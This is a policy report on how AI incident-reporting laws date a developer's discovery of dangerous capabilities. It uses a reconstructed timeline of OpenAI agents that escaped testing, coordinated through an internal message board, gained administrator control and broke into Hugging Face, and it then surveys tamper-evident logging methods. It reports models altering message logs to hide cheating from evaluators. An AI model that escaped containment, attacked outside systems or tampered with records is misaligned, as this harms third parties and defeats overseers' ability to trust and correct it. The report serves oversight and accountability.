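The states have one channel through which they could learn of a capability before an incident or a release. California's rule, quoted on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where developers file their reports, requires a large developer to send the office summaries of its assessments of whether its own internal use of its models could lead to a catastrophe. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules, but under those the authority must agree to a different schedule.

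Reporting every three months can delay urgent news. If Tarn sent its summaries at the end of each quarter and finished its assessment on 3 April, California officials would first read about the model on 30 June, 88 days after the committee's decision and 102 days after the engineer saw the result. The rule doesn't require developers to report when anyone first saw the evidence, and it only works if there is an assessment to summarise. Illinois requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess the risks of internal use, but they still have considerable freedom over when and how thoroughly they do it.

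The summaries could still help to date a discovery, because they give the government a series of documents. If Tarn's summary at the end of March had described its models as posing little danger, and an investigator later found the engineer's message of 20 March, the state could compare the two. In Illinois, the summary might also break the law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

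### Europe's staged deadlines

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. An inspector could check the date against records of computer use, which is much easier than working out what a committee believed. But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

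Developers of these models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets a series of deadlines for these reports, counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
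| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Staged reporting suits the way companies learn, because the first report can be short and uncertain. Under the Code, reports should give the incident's start and end dates, or the best available estimates. The Code does not list the date the company learned of its model's part in the incident, so an official reading the report would face the same difficulty as one in California.

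Europe is stricter about records. Companies that follow the Code keep information on serious incidents for at least five years, and a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. If Tarn had followed the Code, an inspector in 2030 should still be able to find the model's score of 14 out of 20 tasks and the committee's decision of 3 April. What the engineer saw on 20 March could still be missing, because it was neither an evaluation result nor a decision.

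The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so and is not bound by the Code's exact deadlines or retention periods.

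### The bills in Congress

Besides setting a 72-hour deadline, the FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer would count as very large if, over a three-year period, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organisation would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, which would let outsiders see what the developer knew. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

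If the organisation determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan). The referral would not require an incident, so a capability alone might be enough if the risk was present or impending. The referral would also leave a dated document written by someone other than the developer.

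The bill would displace much of the state legislation. The summary describes a clause that bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies would gain a single set of rules. California would probably lose its 15-day deadline, which matters little if a 72-hour federal deadline replaces it, but states could also no longer add their own requirement for a discovery date. Moran's bill has no clause barring new state obligations.

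Neither bill has become law. The text of Moran's bill is dated 23 June 2026, and the text of Obernolte's is dated 22 July. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects it in the first part of 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

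### California's plans since August 2026

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. This gap has put pressure on the state to widen the law's definition of what it covers. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

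OpenAI's proposal would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It might not cover a test showing that a model could do this to a practice target, depending on how legislators defined "conduct".

The request came in the last days of the legislative session. In September Newsom signed two related laws. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither will produce results quickly. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the independent organisations. The order also asks for advice by 16 November on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events that developers must report.

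That advice, published on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, state authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. For now these are proposals, and SB 53 still gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it.

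Independent testing during training could do more than a wider definition of incidents to establish when developers learned of dangerous capabilities. If an outside tester found such a capability and told the developer, the tester's report would show the latest date the developer could have learned of it. The state would still depend on a company's records to date what the company finds in its own tests, and Newsom's announcement includes no proposal that developers record when they make a discovery.

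## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, date by date

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later published a detailed account of what the models did and what its staff noticed. From that account, we can work out when each trigger would have started a reporting clock. The dates vary widely, from late May to some time after 28 July, mainly because OpenAI first saw signs of what its models could do long before it learned of the break-in.

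### Who knew what

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The models were running as agents, able to take long series of actions without a person directing each step. In May, during training, some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, which OpenAI calls a message board. Nobody had meant the agents to communicate. By late June, agents were using the message board while they worked on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability.

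| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known stray file to the internal service | Apparently nobody |
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents | Apparently nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this, and an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call responders, who trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
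| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and responders find that an intruder has had administrator control of the service | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | The same people |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it | Staff who read the news and, the next day, contact Hugging Face as a customer |
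| 19 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym tests | Security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Security staff, who conclude that OpenAI's models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | Everyone |

OpenAI made the final connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack.

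The responders who handled the alert of 27 June worked out that the agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know the board existed. The internal team had also seen it, about six weeks before the break-in. At least two groups of employees therefore knew about the board, but neither got word of it to the people who decided whether to restart the tests.

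The technical report records what machines did much more precisely than what people did. Its closing list of key events gives times to the minute, beginning at 07:59 on 20 April, but leaves out the late-May sighting and the 27 June alert. Those appear only in the main text, which places the sighting "around the same time" as events of 26 May. The report doesn't identify the team or the people the team told, which a discovery record would have done.

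The public also learned of these two dates late, when OpenAI published them three months after the first sighting. Neither date appears in the first post, from OpenAI (2026) on 21 July, or in Willison's timeline of the August talk.

### When OpenAI learned of the break-in

For the break-in itself, the triggers all fall between 19 and 21 July. The alert of 19 July was the earliest signal any employee saw, although it concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July the two companies compared what they had found, which first gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to believe that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The technical report doesn't give the hour when executives heard, but they must have known by 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

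| What OpenAI learned | Trigger | Discovery date | 72-hour deadline | 7-day deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The break-in | Any employee sees a signal | 19 July | 22 July | 26 July | 3 August |
| The break-in | Reasonable belief | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |
| The break-in | Officer told, or formal decision | 21 July at the latest | 24 July | 28 July | 5 August |
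| The capability | Any employee sees a signal | About 26 May | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| The capability | Reasonable belief, on a strict view | 27 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| The capability | Reasonable belief, on a lenient view; officers told in part | 5 July | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| The capability | Committee decides | After 28 July | After 31 July | After 4 August | After 12 August |

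OpenAI published its post on 21 July, before every deadline for reporting the break-in. A blog post is not a report to an authority, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

The speed of reporting made little difference to Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Even the shortest reporting period, if it ran from the discovery of the break-in, would have started a week after the agents had finished.

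### When OpenAI learned what its models could do

The capability at issue is carrying out a cyberattack without human help. OpenAI already had some evidence of it before May, since tests like ExploitGym are designed to measure hacking ability. But nobody had established that the models would use that ability on real systems they had not been told to attack.

The late-May sighting was better evidence of this tendency than of the ability, because an agent that reaches a forbidden website has ignored a limit but hasn't necessarily done anything difficult. The 27 June alert was more serious, since responders could see agents using one internal service to reach other parts of the network. By 5 July the evidence was strong. The agents had taken control of commercial software through a flaw its maker didn't know about. OpenAI reported the flaw to that company on 6 July.

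The lenient date in the table seems the fairest one for a reasonable belief. However, the technical report doesn't state that responders knew on 5 July that the intruder was a model, though they did cancel the agents' credentials that day.

On 28 July, OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group and board-level safety committee would consider the incident under the Preparedness Framework after the company completed its review. A rule that dated OpenAI's knowledge from committee review would therefore not yet have given a date.

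Agents first took data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Counted from the late-May sighting, all three deadlines would have passed by then. Counted from 27 June, the 72-hour and seven-day deadlines would have passed, but the 15-day deadline would have fallen one day after the break-in began. Counted from 5 July, only the 72-hour deadline would have passed. A report to a state office wouldn't have stopped the tests by itself, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask why the tests were resuming on 7 July.

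What OpenAI knew also depends on whose knowledge a court counts. If a court pooled what employees knew, as the jury instruction in *Bank of New England* allowed, then by 27 June OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission, were exchanging messages and were moving through its network. A court that refused to pool would have to ask what the on-call responders understood on their own. They understood most of this, since they had identified both the message board and the movement through the network.

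On 19 July, agents running a different research model regained administrator access inside OpenAI's systems. On 6 August, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model from the same family. The two models had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the July episode didn't establish what Astra could do. But if a law counted evidence from closely related models, Astra's discovery date could be up to 18 days earlier.

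### How much hindsight explains

OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but says this is clear only with hindsight. That is a fair defence for much of the timeline, which the company reconstructed by searching millions of past runs with monitoring software improved using what it had learned about the incident. Readers of the finished timeline will see the file of 20 April as the first step towards the Hugging Face incident, but in April it was one stray file among an enormous number of agent actions.

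The task facing the responders on 27 June was also harder than it now appears. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so probing a network could easily look like part of the assignment. Small-scale cheating was familiar too, since according to OpenAI, all current frontier models sometimes find unintended ways to score well.

Hindsight is a weaker defence when people saw the behaviour and understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report by saying that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" warnings. These are different faults, because staff can't act on a warning they haven't seen. But on 27 June staff read the alert, traced its cause correctly and advised that the test could continue, so we can judge that advice by what they knew that day. They may have had good reasons, such as a belief that the agents could not leave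 the network, but the technical report doesn't give any. A dated note of those reasons might now be OpenAI's best evidence that the decision was sensible.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Its employees had seen the message board about 46 days before the break-in. The larger failure was therefore in passing information on, though better software would have helped. OpenAI seems to agree, since it is also writing rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

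Outside investigators have not filled in the missing details. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the models' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. The news site Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited their examination to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late-May sighting. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI had responded.

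### Officials ask for the discovery documents

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, they asked for all materials on OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion and warned that courts could impose sanctions if evidence was lost or destroyed. They also argued that OpenAI had been on notice of the risks, citing press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls.

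A company that receives such a letter will normally impose a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting documents because a lawsuit or investigation is expected. A hold cannot recover documents that were already deleted. By 3 August, messages about the late-May sighting were about ten weeks old, and none of the state frontier AI laws had required OpenAI to keep them.

On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena under its consumer protection law. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) repeats the request for material on discovery or awareness. It also requires OpenAI to name everyone involved in the testing and every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model testing. For each event it identifies, OpenAI must list everyone it believes knew of the event. For any relevant document that no longer exists, it must state who destroyed it,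 when and why.

Alabama is in effect asking OpenAI to reconstruct a discovery record. The subpoena came two days before OpenAI published the May and June dates and mentions neither, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover both. OpenAI responded that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities and the public when its review was complete (KQ2, 2026, republishing CNN). Mission Local reported that California's attorney general had also opened an investigation. Later lawsuits may use what these inquiries find.

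### Why California's law did not apply

On 10 August, at a hearing of two Assembly committees, privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also said the state had learned of the recent incidents from voluntary public statements. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), shows that the two discussed computing power, spending, deaths and damage, but not deception, the one part of the definition that might have applied.

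*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the incident against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Of the definition's four parts, only the one on deception could apply, because the other three require actual harm. The deception part has three elements.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deception, but the facts public in July did not show whether the models had tried to hide anything. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably satisfied, because ExploitGym was meant to test hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED had read the exclusion more broadly, to cover this kind of evaluation, but the narrower reading fits the wording of the law better. Third, the deception must demonstrate a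 materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found this element the hardest to satisfy, since the incident hurt nobody and fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

The August technical report strengthens the evidence of deception. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, but it found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers. On the third element, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This admission doesn't prove the specific increase in risk that the law requires.

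The new evidence also shows how a complicated definition of a critical safety incident can delay the discovery date. If this incident met the definition only because of the attempts to tamper with logs, OpenAI could argue that it discovered the incident only when its reviewers found the tampering, perhaps weeks after 20 July, even though the break-in was already public by then.

### What OpenAI's proposal would have covered

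On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 in a way that would have covered the break-in, in which agents got past another company's security and took private data. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor their unreleased models for conduct that "could" have such results. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

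The proposal would probably have made less difference on the earlier dates. In late May and on 27 June, staff saw agents misusing OpenAI's own systems. On 5 July the agents had taken over another company's software, but it was running on OpenAI's machines and, as far as we know, held none of that company's secrets. Much would depend on how the word "could" is interpreted. If it covers what an agent could do elsewhere, 5 July would count, because an agent that defeats one company's security can presumably defeat another's. The duty to monitor might have helped more than the wider definition, because it would have required OpenAI to look for such incidents.

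Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called on 3 August for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

The national law that OpenAI wants might go further. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for the law's requirements to be based on capability. Depending on its wording, such a rule could start a deadline once there was evidence like that of 5 July, before any outside company was harmed.

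### Events that turn up in old logs

After OpenAI's disclosure, other developers searched their own records. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 old test logs. Anthropic found three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI also reviewed its own logs and found more cases, in which models had used other people's exposed passwords on outside services.

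Outsiders found some events before the developer did. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported in September that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller had traced activity by OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face to 13 May. He found that the agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test for weaknesses. Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that this led to a breach or was part of the July attack. Two people familiar with a separate case involving the software repository RubyGems told Reuters that OpenAI's staff learned their AI was responsible only after a safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity.

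It is fairer to start a reporting deadline on the date a person recognises the event in the log than on the date the log recorded it. If the deadline ran from the log date, Anthropic's three cases could have been overdue on the day it found them, while a competitor that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report. The log date still belongs in the record.

Such a rule would again need a deadline for reading logs, which could be counted from the day a developer has good reason to look. For Anthropic and the other developers running similar tests, that day was 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack. Anthropic searched promptly and disclosed its cases within days.

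When an outsider finds the event and tells the developer, the date of that message is the latest date on which the developer can claim to have learned of it. The developer doesn't control that date, just as a drug company doesn't control when a doctor calls.

OpenAI's discovery of the 13 May activity is harder to date, because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI said it had disclosed the event in its August report, which describes an agent using an exposed Hugging Face account that day to look for a file. The researchers replied that the probing seemed to go beyond that description. If the probing was part of the same event, OpenAI had discovered it by 26 August, but if it was a separate event, the discovery may date from September, when Wiedermann-Moeller found it. A log entry that records only a borrowed account would not show whether anyone at OpenAI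 had noticed what the agent did with it.

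## How to make a date hard to falsify

Most of the dates in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident come from the company's own computers, and outsiders cannot easily check them. A computer's administrator can usually change a file and its date without leaving an obvious trace. AI models can do this too, and some of OpenAI's tried to alter message logs to hide their cheating. A few well-understood techniques are enough to build a tamper-evident log, which lets outsiders detect any later change or deletion. Such a log is little help if the company never records the event.

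### Fingerprints, chains and timestamps

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "14 of 20" to "4 of 20" in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, gives an outsider the hash of a test result on 9 March and produces the file two years later. The outsider can hash the file and compare the two hashes to see whether it has changed.

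A hash chain also protects the order of entries, because each new entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 200 in a log of 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. The forger can correct entry 201, but that changes its hash, so entry 202 must be corrected too, and so on to the end. On a computer that Tarn controls, rewriting all of those entries would take a fraction of a second. The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside Tarn holds a recent hash from it.

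For a trusted timestamp, that outsider is a time-stamping authority, a service with a reliable clock. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the usual procedure. Tarn sends the authority a hash of the record. The authority adds the time and a serial number, then signs all three with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the authority can produce. The signed token proves that the record existed by that time. The authority never receives the record, so the test result stays secret.

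Someone who steals the authority's signing key can produce backdated tokens. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities to protect against this. They also recommend periodically timestamping old tokens again, because a signing key does not stay secure forever. This matters for a record that a court may need ten years later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, though the finding did not affect any system in use.

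### One hash for a million entries

A large developer may run thousands of tests a day. A Merkle tree lets it date every entry in its test log with one timestamp, instead of buying one for each, and prove a single entry without showing an outsider the whole log. Software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so a timestamp on the root dates every entry beneath it.

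Tarn can prove that the fourth entry is in a log of eight, without showing the checker the other seven, by supplying three hashes: one for the third entry, one for the first pair, and one for the last four entries together. The checker hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with the third entry's hash to get the hash of the second pair. Combining that with the first pair's hash gives the hash of the first half, and combining that with the hash of the last four gives the root. If this root matches the one Tarn published, the entry was in the log.

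Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes a second kind of proof, which shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. A developer that had dropped an old entry could not produce this proof. For a log of a million entries, it takes at most 21 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies this kind of log to the actions of AI agents, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

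### Committing to a result without revealing it

A hash hides a long report but not a short answer. Tarn's score on 20 tasks can take only 21 values, so if Tarn hashed the score alone, a competitor could hash all 21 and see which one matched. Tarn can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it leaks nothing about the record, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it later to show a different record.

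For the benchmark that ran on 9 March, the steps could be:

1. At 02:15 the test software writes the result, the model version and the test settings to a file, adds a random number, and hashes the file.
2. At midnight the software builds a Merkle tree from the day's hashes, gets a timestamp on the root, and publishes the root.
3. Tarn keeps the file, with its random number, and the few hashes that connect it to the root.
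4. In 2028 a court asks what Tarn's tests had found by the end of that day. Tarn hands over what it kept, and an expert recomputes the root and compares it with the published one.

Until then, outsiders know only that Tarn published a root on 9 March. The timestamp shows that the file existed by midnight, but the 02:15 time is still Tarn's own claim. That is precise enough for a seven-day deadline, but for a 24-hour deadline Tarn should publish a root every hour.

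Anthropic already uses commitments for a related purpose. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described flaws that the model had found in widely used software, most of them still unfixed. To support these claims without helping attackers, they published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged in a footnote that the commitments proved nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

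The company has since built a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document in a fixed format that includes the time of discovery. Anthropic never removes a hash, and withdrawn entries stay visible. But the date beside each hash comes from the company's own records, and Anthropic warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can confirm only the day the hash appeared on the page, and only if someone saved a copy. A trusted timestamp on each update would solve this. The ledger covers flaws in other people's software, but the same method would work for evidence of what a model can do.

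### A public log for the web

The largest system of this kind protects websites. A site proves its identity with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. As agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* explains, an authority sends the details of each new certificate to several logs, which return signed receipts. A browser won't load a site whose certificate has too few receipts.

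Certificate authorities log billions of certificates a year. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that five organisations run the logs that hold most of them, and that many logs contain more than two billion entries. Operators have constant trouble with databases and storage, and have had to retire some logs after failures. McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reports that a new design makes huge logs easier to run. A dozen frontier developers would produce far fewer entries, so size should not be an obstacle.

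Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can still show different people different versions of a log. If Tarn ran its own log, it could give a regulator one root and an auditor another. To guard against this, the regulator and auditor would have to compare roots, or Tarn would have to publish its roots where everyone sees the same page.

Publishing an entry also doesn't mean anyone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina logged them, but Cloudflare did not notice until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued, even though it runs logs itself and sells a service that watches them. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that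 its software did not send alerts for certificates of this type. It also had too many certificates for its staff to review by hand, and had left alerts off for some of its own domains because the alerts were too noisy. Staff then mishandled two reports from outsiders before a third got through.

Certificate Transparency works because a certificate is useless until its owner shows it to a browser, and the browser checks for receipts. A developer can learn from a test result without showing it to anyone, so no outsider would notice that the result was missing from the log. A law could forbid the release of a model until the developer produced receipts for a fixed list of tests, but it would not cover unplanned tests, which produced some of the strongest evidence about Astra.

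### Audit trails in drug and securities law

Regulators have required trustworthy electronic records for decades without relying on this cryptography. Part 11 of the FDA's regulations covers electronic records that drug and device companies keep under the agency's rules. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. If Tarn were subject to Part 11 and someone changed the score of 14 to 4, an inspector would see both numbers and the time of the change.

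Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* calls this clause one of the least fully implemented requirements for computer systems in the drug industry, although it has been in force since 1997. Many companies record who changed what and when, and assume this is enough.

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 used to require stockbrokers to keep electronic records in "write once, read many" storage, which physically or technically prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing them. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a broker may now use an ordinary system if it can recreate the original record after someone modifies or deletes it, and if it keeps a complete audit trail, including the time of every change and, where applicable, the person who made it. The SEC wanted to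 let firms use the systems they already ran their business on. An AI law could similarly let developers use their existing test software.

Both rules have gaps that matter for discovery dates. Their audit trails cover creating, changing and deleting a record, but not viewing it. They would have secured the 9 March date on Tarn's log, but would not have shown that an engineer opened it on 20 March. Neither audit-trail provision requires an outsider to confirm the time, so an inspector has to trust the company's clock and administrators.

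The SEC's audit trail also applies only to records that a broker must keep. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that the trail covers a broker's daily record of trades, but not each update to that information during the day. A similar AI rule would require a full history of the safety committee's final decision, but might require none for the engineer's first notes. To cover those notes, a legislature would have to name raw test results and first sightings of a dangerous capability as required records.

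### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. This prevents a company from inventing a safety test after an accident and claiming to have run it before release. But a developer that has missed a reporting deadline wants to appear to have learned of the danger later than it did, and a timestamp doesn't prevent that. Tarn could wait until 3 April to write down what its engineer saw on 20 March, and the 3 April timestamp would be genuine.

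The record can also be false from the start, which a hash cannot detect. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on AI memory that publishes hashes of its own test data, warns that the hashes do not stop a malicious reporter from inventing a test run or choosing favourable results from runs outside the official software.

With timestamps alone, a company could even prepare two conflicting records. Under the standard procedure, the token does not identify who requested it. Tarn could therefore timestamp one record with a score of 14 and another with a score of 4, then reveal whichever was more useful. If a law required every record to go into one numbered log, the log would contain both, and an auditor could ask Tarn to open them.

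### Finding what is missing

The best protection against omissions is to log tests automatically, so that staff don't choose what to record. The software that runs evaluations can write one entry when a test starts, before anyone knows the score, and another when it ends. Even a test cancelled halfway would then leave a record. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a proposed standard, makes public logging part of a website's certificate. Similarly, test software could withhold a score until an outside log had returned a receipt.

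Each entry should also have a sequence number. If the log goes from 4,811 to 4,813, an auditor will ask about 4,812. The numbers reveal deleted entries but not tests that never went through the software, such as attacks an engineer tries in a chat window. To find those, an auditor needs a list that the test team doesn't control, such as the company's billing records for computing time.

Spot audits can then compare the two lists. Suppose Tarn ran 10,000 test jobs in a year and 200 of them are missing from the log. An auditor who checks 100 jobs at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the missing ones. But if Tarn hid only the one job that mattered, the chance falls to 1%. Spot audits are therefore much better at catching sloppy or habitual omissions than a rare, deliberate one.

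When a result is missing from the record, the likeliest source is someone who saw it. Employees need a way to report an omission to someone other than the manager who may have caused it. They should also be able to add entries that the company cannot delete. If Tarn's engineer had written "14 of 20, looks serious" in such a log on 20 March, the company could not later have dated its knowledge to April. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) similarly proposes keeping a lasting record of "who saw what" and having developers secure their logs and model versions before anyone settles on an explanation.

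Software can record part of this automatically by noting who opens each result and when. This access record would narrow the dispute, though someone can open a result without understanding it. For Tarn, the record would show that nobody opened the log between 9 and 20 March.

Developers also need to store copies elsewhere, because a hash cannot restore a deleted file. If Tarn deleted its result of 9 March, the published root would prove only that some record had existed. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence, but they still would not know the score. Tarn could send an encrypted copy to an independent custodian each day. Brokers once had to give a third party access to their electronic records so that it could supply them to regulators. The SEC changed its rules in 2022 to let a senior executive of the firm do this instead, which is cheaper but less independent.

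Outside testers can also keep copies of their own findings, though their contracts may forbid publishing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### Cost, secrecy and verified tests

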